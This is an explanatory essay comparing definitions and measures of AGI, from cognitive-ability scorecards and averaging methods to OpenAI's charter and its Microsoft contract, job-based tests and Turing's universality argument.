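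*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rival definition and scores AI systems against it. It defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth of what such a person can do and how well they do it. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI; Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims made for AI; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of intelligence on which the definition is based.

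That theory is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after three psychologists. It comes from about a century of giving people batteries of mental tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together. If people who do well at one memory test usually do well at another, the two tests probably draw on a common ability. Researchers find these groups of related tests with a statistical method called factor analysis. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory.

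Hendrycks and colleagues took ten domains from the theory and made each worth 10 points, so that a score of 100% means AGI. They then graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
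| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of made-up words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarize the ending of a story the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
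| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Write down what a speaker says | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly find the largest number in a list | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored zero in four domains. GPT-5 scored zero in only one, long-term memory storage, but it also scored zero on parts of other domains. It got no points for reasoning about images, such as recognizing a rotated shape, or for judging music. All 4 of its points for memory retrieval came from producing ideas fluently, and it got none of the 4 available for avoiding made-up facts.

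These models score zero for storage because using them does not change the numbers set during training. Within a conversation, a model can use anything in its context window, the text it can take in at once, but it keeps nothing from the conversation afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and consider it perhaps the most important obstacle to AGI.

Developers work around the problem by putting whole documents, or records of earlier work, into the context window. They also reduce made-up facts by letting a model search the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and do not credit them as memory. The summaries of old material that helped GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 would presumably count as contortions too.

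This treatment fits poorly with DeepMind's principle that only results matter. If a system with good notes can do everything a system with a good memory could do, it is hard to see what it lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that it can't do everything, because the workaround is inefficient and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Experiments can check this claim because it is about results. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. But they note that if a system looks up a historical date, the test measures its ability to search, not its memory. They suggest giving the human volunteers the same tools.

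Anyone can repeat the grading, because the definition specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions and people judge the answers themselves. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the test, but also means two graders may disagree. The published scores cover only models from 2023 and 2025. Newer models may well score higher, particularly in on-the-spot reasoning, which for Hendrycks and colleagues includes puzzles like those in the ARC-AGI tests. In October 2025 they thought it unlikely that any system would reach 100% within a year.

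### What an average hides

A total of 57% suggests that GPT-5 was somewhat more than halfway to AGI. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that adding up the domains lets strength in one make up for a complete absence of another. He argues that abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, so the weakest one can hold back the rest. His remedy is to use the generalized mean, a family of averages that includes the ordinary one:

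$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $n$ is the number of domains, $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$ as a fraction of full marks, and $p$ controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. At $p = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary average (the arithmetic mean). As $p$ falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined at $p = 0$, where the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores, replaces it.

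Suppose one system has perfect scores of 1 in nine domains and zero in the tenth, while a second system scores 0.9 in all ten. Both have an arithmetic mean of 0.9, although the first completely lacks one ability and the second is very good at everything. The geometric mean is 0 for the first system, because multiplying anything by zero gives zero, and 0.9 for the second.

| Kind of mean | Nine scores of 1 and one of 0 | Ten scores of 0.9 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
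|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic ($p = 1$) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 27% | 58% |
| Halfway ($p = 0.5$) | 0.81 | 0.90 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric ($p = 0$) | 0 | 0.90 | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic ($p = -1$) | 0 | 0.90 | 0% | 0% |

The percentages come from Fourati, whose starting figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the current one. He averages the results over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1 and gets 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

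GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, since it scored zero for memory storage. The table gives 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth to keep a single zero from making the whole mean zero. With the same substitution, the system with nine perfect scores would get about 25%. If he had used one thousandth instead, GPT-5 would have scored about 31%. The result therefore depends heavily on the substitute value, which isn't based on anything about intelligence.

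The measure also rises sharply when a model first shows signs of a missing ability. Fourati considers a future model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% for memory storage. On the current domain scores, the arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, while the plain geometric mean would jump from 0 to 54%. A large jump may be right if poor memory limits all the other abilities, but the formula would give the same jump for any other domain that started at zero.

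As support, Fourati points out that 24% is much closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which ranged from about 10% to 18% depending on the version. This is weak evidence, because the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of the way to AGI are different quantities that need not match.

More seriously, the strict versions give strange results for people. A deaf adult who excelled at everything else would have roughly nine perfect scores and a zero for auditory processing. The geometric mean would rate this person's general intelligence at zero, which is absurd. The arithmetic mean gives a more sensible 90%, but even that does not strictly meet the definition.

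Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded that their total could mislead, giving the example of a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory. They recommend publishing the ten domain scores along with the total, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. Doubling the weight of mathematics would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 61%, and doubling the weight of memory storage would lower it to 52%, so moderate changes to the weights do not change the total much.

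Fourati's objection concerns partial scores. A system averages 100% only if it has full marks in every domain, and then every type of mean is 100%. The objection is a good reason not to read 57% as "57% of the way there", but it doesn't affect the definition of AGI.

DeepMind treats the level of AGI as a floor, with peaks of ability above it. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) add a separate number for unevenness, often called jaggedness. For each task, they calculate how far the model is from the human average in standard deviations, a common measure of how much people vary. The jaggedness index is the spread of those results.

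In one illustration, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which gives an unevenness index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations, and the index fell to 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to profile a system's abilities. A low index also doesn't show ability, since a system that was equally bad at everything would score 0. But measuring unevenness separately from the level of ability avoids having to decide how much one should offset the other.

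### Which people are the standard?

Legg's early definition of AGI was a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Morris and colleagues criticized it for not specifying which people. Later proposals specify this, but they use different groups. Morris and colleagues' levels of AGI use skilled adults, with a separate group for each task. The ten-domain definition uses a well-educated adult. Cognitive profiles use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma in the United States.

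The choice of comparison group can greatly change a system's rating. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 adults can program, and a system programs better than 10 of those 50 and all 950 who can't. Its programming is at the 96th percentile of adults, which is close to exceptional, but only the 20th percentile of programmers, which is below competent.

Both standards are valid. Comparing a machine with everyone shows whether it has the abilities of an ordinary person, while comparing it with programmers is more useful to somebody deciding whether to hire a programmer. But mixing the two standards in a single profile causes problems. The Gemini illustration does this by using people described as experts for mathematics and people in general for the puzzles.

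Most people would also fail a standard that requires average ability in every faculty. If the ten faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them. They are correlated, so the true share is higher, but it is still a minority. A machine that met this standard would beat at least half of the sample at each faculty, though not the same half each time, and its abilities would be more even than those of nearly everyone in the sample. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly say that their own top score represents someone who has mastered every domain, which a college degree does not guarantee.

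Legg's minimal AGI is perhaps closest to what people mean by "as capable as a person", but no one can test for it until the terms "most humans" and "typically" in its definition are given numbers. In their jaggedness paper, Morris and colleagues accept that individual people also have uneven abilities, so they compare machines with groups of people instead. This sets aside Gopnik's more radical view that people don't have general intelligence either.

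### Do human tests measure the same thing in a machine?

A short intelligence test can reveal a lot about a person, including abilities it doesn't test, because people who do well at a few reasoning puzzles tend to reason well elsewhere. The domains of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory summarize such patterns in people, but the same patterns may not hold in a machine.

The published scores include combinations that hardly any adult would show. GPT-4 got full marks for writing but no credit for reading tasks such as giving the missing letter in "do_r". An adult who couldn't answer would probably be unable to read, and certainly unable to write an essay. GPT-4 fails for a different reason. It receives text in chunks that often contain several letters, so it has trouble with individual letters but not with meaning. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage.

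Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 which found that many abilities of AI systems improve with the computing power used to train them. Machine abilities may therefore be correlated to some extent, as human abilities are. That doesn't mean they fall into the same ten groups, because a larger training run could improve many unrelated abilities at once.

Supporters of the approach have taken precautions. Hendrycks and colleagues treat success on any particular set of questions as necessary but usually not sufficient, and they want graders to rephrase questions in case a model has memorized the answers. Burnell and colleagues call for several kinds of task per faculty, so that a quirk of one format doesn't determine the result. Morris and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers must check whether a human psychological test suits machines before using it in a test for AGI.

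These measures help, but they do not show that a high score on a cognitive test predicts anything about practical work. Morris and colleagues say in their jaggedness paper that this needs research, and Burnell and colleagues agree that the link between their ten faculties and real performance still lacks evidence. Burnell and colleagues also expect machines to have abilities outside those faculties. For example, some machines can already sense distance with lasers, which a test built around people would give no credit for.

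Failures seem easier to interpret than successes. A system that can't recall yesterday's instructions can't do a job that depends on them, whatever psychologists think of the theory. A high score for reasoning is less informative, because the system may have reached it by a method that doesn't work on other problems.

### Can the mind be separated from the body and from other people?

The theory of human mental abilities includes more abilities than these definitions use. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), McGrew's version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. The full list includes smell, touch and the sense of bodily movement.

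Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or moving parts. This is reasonable up to a point, since nobody thinks a person becomes less intelligent by losing the use of their hands. But in Mitchell's account of the history, definitions dropped physical tasks while robots were still struggling with them, which suggests a less principled reason for the exclusion. Morris and colleagues exclude physical abilities in the same passage where they mention that these seem to lag behind other abilities. They hold that physical abilities make a system more general but are not required for AGI. They also allow that a machine might need a body to acquire some of its knowledge of the world, in which case robots would be part of the route to AGI but not part of its definition.

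*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory of human abilities but gives half of its generality score to a single domain covering sensing and movement. The other half is the average of four kinds of reasoning: quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal. A disembodied system that was perfect at all four would score 50%, whereas under the ten-domain definition its lack of a body would not lower its score. The theory describes which abilities people have, but it does not determine how much each should count toward AGI, just as the mathematics of universal intelligence did not determine the choice of reference machine.

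The boundary around mental abilities is also unclear in practice. The ten-domain definition excludes motor skills but awards points for moving a mouse pointer quickly and for fast reactions. Burnell and colleagues include control of a robot body under the faculty of generation but don't treat speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. A faster data center could therefore raise a model's score under the ten-domain definition without changing its cognitive profile under Burnell and colleagues' scheme.

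Social ability is a harder case, because it is clearly mental and much human work depends on it. Burnell and colleagues make it one of their ten faculties and expect a system without it to do badly in complex interactions with people. Hendrycks and colleagues give it no domain of its own because, they argue, it appears throughout the others. They place understanding people's feelings under common sense, reading faces under visual processing, and theory of mind (working out what somebody else knows or believes) under reasoning.

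In one theory-of-mind question, a shopper carries a can of moldy chips to the checkout, and the system must say whether she is likely to know about the mold. GPT-5 received full marks for theory of mind, but the category is worth 2 points out of 100, so a system could fail every question in it and still score 98%. Such questions test whether a system can keep track of what another person knows. Calming an angry customer or noticing that a colleague is too embarrassed to ask for help requires much more.

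## Is AGI a machine that can do most paid work?

People who define AGI by paid work look at which jobs a machine could do, without first settling which mental abilities those jobs require. An employer hiring someone to calm angry customers can do the same, by giving a candidate the job and seeing how it goes, without knowing whether the work draws on common sense or on theory of mind. But jobs, unlike mental abilities, change with prices, laws and the machines themselves.

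### The charter definition, term by term

Under OpenAI's charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the same document, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. To keep that promise, OpenAI would have to know what counts as success, but nearly every term in the definition is open to interpretation.

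"Highly autonomous" seems meant to exclude tools that need an operator. A combine harvester outperforms any farmhand with a scythe, but it usually needs a driver. OpenAI did not say how long a system must work without help. METR's working definition requires projects lasting months. Requiring complete independence would be too strict, since human employees also get training, instructions and corrections.

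"Outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans. Morris and colleagues placed the charter's standard near the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but it could equally mean the average worker. Elon Musk read it far more loosely. According to Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*, his 2024 lawsuit claimed that GPT-4 was already AGI, and he pointed to OpenAI's own report that the model outperformed people. Mitchell's warning about exam scores also applies here.

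"Most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages, and the choice can determine whether a machine counts as AGI. In the following invented economy, a machine is better than people at two of four kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Share of tasks | Share of hours | Share of wages | Machine is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical work and customer service | 15% | 20% | 15% | Yes |
| Software, finance and law | 25% | 15% | 40% | Yes |
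| Management and sales | 20% | 20% | 25% | No |
| Building, cleaning and hands-on care | 40% | 45% | 20% | No |
| **Machine's share of all work** | **40%** | **35%** | **55%** | |
| **Machine's share of non-physical work** | **67%** | **64%** | **69%** | |

The machine is AGI if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by tasks or hours. Tasks are the least reliable unit, because "answering email" can be one task or fifty depending on who draws up the list. The machine could also qualify without being able to manage people or sell anything, so doing "most" work falls some way short of doing all information work.

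The last row leaves out physical work, and the machine then passes on every measure. But OpenAI's charter does not exclude physical work. If physical work earns 20% of all wages, a machine without a body has to be better than humans at 62.5% of the remaining work, by wages, to reach half of the total. If physical work earns half of all wages or more, no machine without a body can pass.

"Economically valuable" presumably means paid. Parents who look after their own children do valuable work, but a count based on wages excludes it because it is unpaid. The same care counts if the parents pay a nursery to provide it.

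The charter definition also sets no limit on cost, so a machine can meet it without replacing anyone. If a machine reviews a contract better than a lawyer but uses $5,000 worth of computing where the lawyer charges $1,000, hardly anybody will use it. A machine can also replace people without meeting the definition. A program that translates a little worse than a professional, but for a fraction of a cent, may take most of the professional's customers.

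### When the list of jobs changes

Most people in England once worked in agriculture. Farm machines now do much of what those people did, yet nobody would say farm machines do most of the work in England. The people moved to other jobs, and food became a small part of what the country produces. The same could happen with AI, and OpenAI did not say which year's jobs its definition refers to.

Suppose an economy has 100 units of work, each worth $1, and machines take over 60 of them. Over the next twenty years the price of that work falls to 10 cents a unit. The people who used to do it move to 60 units of new work, also worth $1 each, which the machines can't do. The machines' share of the economy now depends on whether you count the new work and which year's prices you use.

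| What counts as "work" | Machines' part | Total | Machines' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old jobs at the old prices | $60 | $100 | 60% |
| All present work at present prices | $6 | $106 | 6% |
| Only the jobs people now hold | $0 | $100 | 0% |

The machines pass on the old list and fail on both versions of the new one. The middle figure also depends on how much of the machines' work people buy. If the low price leads them to buy ten times as much, that work is worth $60 out of $160 and its share rises to 38%, although the machines' abilities are the same in every case.

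One option is to require that AI still do most of the work after the economy has adjusted, so that less than half of national income goes to human labor. This demanding standard excludes machines like the tractor, but it can also exclude a very capable AI. If AI could do every office job for almost nothing while builders and nurses remained scarce, nearly all spending on work might go to the builders and nurses, and the AI's share would be too small to meet the standard.

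Fixing the list at one date, say 2018, avoids that result but has a different weakness. Over fifty years, ordinary software might take over most of the tasks on the list, one program at a time, without anybody building a machine that could learn a job it was not made for.

The new jobs are probably the better test of generality, provided we know why people still hold them. If a former clerk can learn a new job in six months and the machine can't learn it at all, the machine lacks an ability close to what Chollet tried to measure. But people may also hold a job the machine could do because they charge less or because customers prefer a person. In that case, the machine's absence from the job is due to prices or preferences and doesn't show that it lacks generality.

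### Hiring the machine

Some narrower definitions avoid part of this difficulty by describing a single worker instead of a whole economy. One is the drop-in remote worker, an AI system that a company could take on much as it takes on a person who works from home. It would get an account, read the company's documents, join calls, ask questions when instructions were unclear and deliver the work. "Drop-in" means the company would not have to rebuild its procedures around the system. This definition leaves out physical work, which the charter includes, but it is stricter in another respect. A company can often automate a job with a fairly limited program by first rearranging the job to suit it, and such a program would not count as a drop-in remote worker.

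To be general, a system would have to be able to fill nearly any remote job, not just one. METR's working definition is roughly a drop-in remote worker for every profession.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, proposed the Turing-AGI Test for such a worker in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026). The test subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work. The subject might train as a call center operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

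The name comes from Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to convince a judge over text chat that it is a person. When the Loebner Prize competition ran this test, imitating human typing errors turned out to be important for fooling the judges. Ng wants to reward useful work instead, but he still lets the judge ask for anything, as in Turing's test. Because the judge doesn't reveal the job in advance, developers can't tune a model to it, as they can, at least indirectly, with a published benchmark.

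Ng's test specifies several things that the charter leaves open. It compares the system with a skilled professional, covers work done through a computer, and requires the system only to equal the professional. The system also gets training and feedback, so it doesn't need more independence than a new employee.

Ng does not say how many jobs a system must be tested on, and the number matters a good deal. A system that can do 80% of all computer jobs to the required standard will pass a test on one randomly chosen job 80% of the time, but if the judge picks ten jobs at random, it will pass all ten tests only about 11% of the time. One pass is therefore poor evidence that a system meets Ng's own definition of AGI, which is AI that can do any intellectual task that a human can.

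A few days may also be too short. A call center operator can learn the basics in that time, but a patent lawyer can't, so a judge who includes training will tend to choose jobs that are easy to learn. Some failures appear only after months, as when an engineer's early design decision makes a later change impossible. Requiring months-long projects, as METR does, would expose those failures but make the test much slower and more expensive.

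Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022), in *The Holon System*, describe AGI as "work on command". They derive this definition from the basic requirements of business and engineering, and use it to oppose two popular views: that large language models make AGI imminent, and that general intelligence can't exist. They argue that a "deployed regression model", their term for the kind of system deep learning produces, cannot meet the requirement. A regression model learns from examples how to turn inputs into outputs, and "deployed" means it is already in use. They also present Holon, their own system, built to meet the requirement.

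Ordering work and seeing whether it gets done is a sensible test, but it is less clear why the result should depend on the method inside the machine. Steunebrink and colleagues had an interest in the answer, since they were offering a different method. They also wrote in 2022, before ChatGPT. Agents that run on language models now take orders for jobs with many steps, and their results are better evidence of what deep learning can do than an argument from 2022.

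### What a measure of work gets right

The strongest argument for economic definitions is that work is what most people want to know about. Ng says the public takes AGI to mean computers as intelligent as people that can do most or all knowledge work. He has seen high-school students avoid certain subjects because they expect AGI to make those subjects pointless, and chief executives plan investments around abilities that he doubts will arrive in time. Knowing an AI system's score for working memory would not help either group much with these decisions.

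Work also tests abilities in combination. A bookkeeper has to remember last month's correction, notice that an invoice looks odd and write a polite message about it. A system with no long-term memory can't make up for that by being brilliant at algebra. A test of real work therefore addresses Fourati's worry about averages without a special kind of mean.

Wages also provide weights that neither AI researchers nor AI companies choose. Hendrycks and colleagues had to choose their own weights, whereas thousands of employers have already decided what each job is worth to them. Wages are far from perfect as weights, since they also reflect how scarce workers are and how well they bargain, but anyone can look them up.

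### Markets, laws and other people's money

Critics object that wages, profits and growth depend on much more than what a machine can do. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone could test a system against the charter's standard without putting it to work in the real world, and what would happen if legal or ethical concerns slowed its use. If two countries have the same medical AI but only one lets it write prescriptions, it will do more of the doctors' work in that country. METR also says that the effect of AGI on wages and employment will depend partly on how fast companies adopt it and on regulatory barriers.

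This objection is much stronger against some economic definitions than others. Ng's test requires no customers and hardly any change in the law, because a judge can set a job privately. The charter definition falls in between, because "outperform" concerns ability but the market determines which work is valuable.

Definitions based on economic effects depend the most on things other than the machine's abilities. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed claims to have reached AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark would be 10% growth in the world economy, a figure Reuters calls improbable. At that rate the economy would double in a little over seven years, compared with more than twenty at the current usual rate of about 3%. Such growth would show that something important had happened, but it would also require power stations, factories and shops to expand,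 and a machine could do every office job in the world for years before they did.

Profit, which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly made part of their definition of AGI, is an even less direct measure because it depends on competition. A company with the only machine that could do all office work might earn enormous profits, but if ten companies had equally good machines, they would compete on price and perhaps none would earn much. Several technology companies have also made hundreds of billions of dollars from phones, software and advertising without building AGI.

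### The Microsoft contract

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". According to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI, which had begun as a nonprofit, wanted AGI to benefit everyone, so it did not want one company to hold the rights to it.

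The contract itself became public in 2026, as an exhibit in Musk's case against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract uses the charter definition but changes "systems" to "a system", which presumably means that a collection of separate narrow programs would not count. The other uncertainties remained, and billions of dollars now depended on them.

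The companies added a financial condition in 2023, according to documents that The Information, a technology news site, described in December 2024. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the test of outperforming people. On that reading, a machine that could do every job would not be AGI under the contract until it could also generate those profits. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit before 2029.

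The $100 billion figure comes from The Information's reporting. The companies did not give it in their public statements about the partnership in October 2025, February 2026 or April 2026, but it fits the sums they were discussing. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion from an investment of about $13 billion. The threshold makes sense as a way to keep investors from losing their rights before they had earned their return, but not as a measure of intelligence. It was vague even as a financial test, because assessing "the ability to generate" profits requires a forecast.

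OpenAI also had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to deny it. Reuters puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at about 20% of OpenAI's revenue, so on revenue of $30 billion, a declaration could have saved OpenAI $6 billion a year. According to Freethink, Musk's lawyers had already argued that OpenAI's board lacked the expertise to decide independently whether the company had reached AGI.

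On October 28, 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI would no longer make the final decision. The companies did not name the panel's members in the announcement or explain what evidence they would use. The decision also became less important, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI arrived before then. In a joint statement on February 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed that they had not changed the contractual definition of AGI or the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it.

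Two months later, on April 27, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement that changed the terms again (Microsoft 2026; OpenAI, *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*).

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license for models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
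| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Panel to verify AGI | Yes | Not mentioned |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The April announcement does not mention AGI, so the companies did not publicly say that they had removed the trigger. Willison inferred it from the wording about technology progress, and the technology news site The Verge came to the same conclusion. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed it in September, telling journalists that AGI was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a mission-related, spiritual concept.

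Other industries have had similar trouble with vague triggers. Reuters compares the contract to catastrophe bonds, which pay an insurer after a disaster such as a hurricane. Early bonds had unclear terms, and one dispute over a 2008 hurricane lasted five years. Newer bonds use triggers that anybody can check, such as the wind speed at a particular place. AGI has no comparable measurement, and Microsoft and OpenAI ended up using calendar dates.

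This doesn't show that the charter definition is meaningless. Companies renegotiate for many reasons, and Microsoft said its own were flexibility, certainty and simplicity. A definition can also describe a goal well enough but be too vague to decide who gets several billion dollars, especially when each side gains from a different answer. But if OpenAI and Microsoft could not rely on the definition, despite having years to refine it and strong financial reasons to do so, others who use it should at least state which workers, which list of jobs and what cost they mean.

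Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has used the term inconsistently. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* notes that he called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before he signed up to the expert panel. In early 2026 he told CNBC that OpenAI had stopped making deals that would end when it reached AGI, because AGI was a "near-term thing". Yet Reuters also cites a report by The Information that part of Amazon's investment could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI.

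## Why would AGI be able to automate all information work?

OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people at most valuable work. Many people expect more, and assume that AGI would automate all information work, the kind that can pass through a computer. They may have any of these claims in mind:

- The ability claim: AGI could do every information task that people can do, at least as well as they do it.
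- The cost claim: AGI could do every one of those tasks more cheaply than a person.
- The replacement claim: employers and customers would actually switch to AGI for all of those tasks, and nobody would do them for pay any more.

Suppose an AI system can write a will as well as any lawyer, using only $3 of computing. This fits both the ability claim and the cost claim. But if the law requires a lawyer to sign the will, or clients like talking to their lawyers, lawyers will keep some of the work and the replacement claim is false. People often argue only for the ability claim and then conclude that AGI will replace everyone who works at a computer.

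### The argument from computation

The main argument for the ability claim has four premises:

1. Information work turns inputs into outputs.
2. The brain that does this work is a physical system, and a computer can in principle match it.
3. A general learner can pick up each new task, so nobody has to build a new machine for it.
4. Developers can copy a system once it has learned.

Almost by definition, information work turns inputs into outputs. A tax adviser receives documents and questions and sends back forms and advice. A machine that sent back equally good forms and advice would have done the job, however it worked inside. The inputs have to include everything relevant that the adviser has learned, such as what a client told her ten years ago.

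Deutsch, a physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, disputes part of this in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). He argues that an AGI would have "no specifiable functionality", meaning no fixed test of whether its output for a given input is right, because a creative thinker changes its goals as it goes along. This fairly describes a novelist or a scientist, but publishers judge novels without a formula for good ones, and they could judge a machine's novels the same way. The lack of a fixed test would make such a machine harder to train and test, but wouldn't make it impossible. A more practical exception is work whose value depends on who did it, such as a minister's apology, which a machine can write but people want to hear from the minister.

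The idea that a computer can match a brain goes back to Alan Turing. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a wheel that clicks round through three positions, with a lever that can stop it and a lamp that lights in one position. A short table gives the wheel's next position for each combination of current position and lever setting. Any computer that stores the table can predict the wheel's behavior by looking up each step in turn. The same method works for any machine that jumps between definite states, as long as the computer has enough storage and speed and the right program. Turing called digital computers universal for this reason, and concluded that nobody needs to design a new machine for each kind of computing.

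Unlike a digital computer, the brain does not jump between definite states. Turing acknowledged that a small error about the size of a nerve impulse may make a large difference to what happens next, so a computer could not predict a brain's exact behavior. But he argued that the computer only has to give the same sort of answers as the brain. Some calculating machines of his day worked with continuous quantities and gave slightly varying values for pi. A digital computer could imitate one by choosing at random among values such as 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15, with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two apart. This kind of imitation is enough for most work, because a client needs a good contract rather than the exact one a particular lawyer would have written on a particular day.

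Deutsch extended the idea from machines to physics in 1985. According to Quanta Magazine (2015), he proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system", which would include a brain. In his 2019 essay, he also argues from universality that if all thinking is computation, human brains can think anything an AGI can, given enough time and memory.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch's interviewer raised an obvious difficulty with this view of people as "universal explainers". In a national literacy survey, between 21% and 24% of American adults were in the lowest group, which includes people who can't add up a bank deposit slip. The interviewer asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Whatever the answer, being able to run any program is different from being able to learn any subject. Every laptop is universal in Turing's sense, apart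 from its limited memory, but it can't give tax advice without the right program. Universality is a good reason to think that a suitable program exists, but not that anyone can find it or afford to run it.

Turing guessed that a program able to pass his imitation game would need about a billion binary digits of storage. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people would need fifty years to write it by hand, if they discarded none of their work. He suggested instead writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain had so little built-in mechanism that something like it would be easy to program, and he expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil. If the method worked, machines might "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields".

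The third premise, that a general learner can pick up each new task, is the most contested of the four. Evidence can show how far current systems fall short of it, but whether an AGI would meet it also depends on how capable a system must be to count as AGI. Most people could not become research mathematicians however long they studied. So a machine that learned only as well as an ordinary person, like Legg's minimal AGI, might do most office jobs and still fail at some information work.

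The statistician I. J. Good gave a reason to expect machines to get past such limits. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quotes his argument from the 1960s in *Technological Singularity*. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it told people how to keep it under control. Good thought that one would probably exist before 2000.

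Good's machine can do all intellectual work by definition, so his argument can't show that such a machine is possible. The argument is more useful when applied to a weaker AGI. A system that was bad at mathematics but excellent at designing AI systems might build another that was good at mathematics. Whether it could depends on how hard the design problem is, which Good's argument doesn't establish.

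AI systems have an advantage over people because what one system learns can be copied to others. Every patent lawyer has to study for years, even though thousands of others have already learned the same material. If a company spent $50 million teaching an AI system patent law and ran 10,000 copies of it, the training would cost $5,000 per copy (these figures are invented). Different copies could also learn different professions, so together they could cover more fields than one person could learn in a lifetime.

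But copying saves only the cost of training. Deutsch points out that each running copy needs its own hardware, which makes copying expensive for an AGI that wants to duplicate itself. It is also expensive for a company that wants 10,000 copies of an AGI patent lawyer. The copying premise therefore supports the cost claim only where running costs are low.

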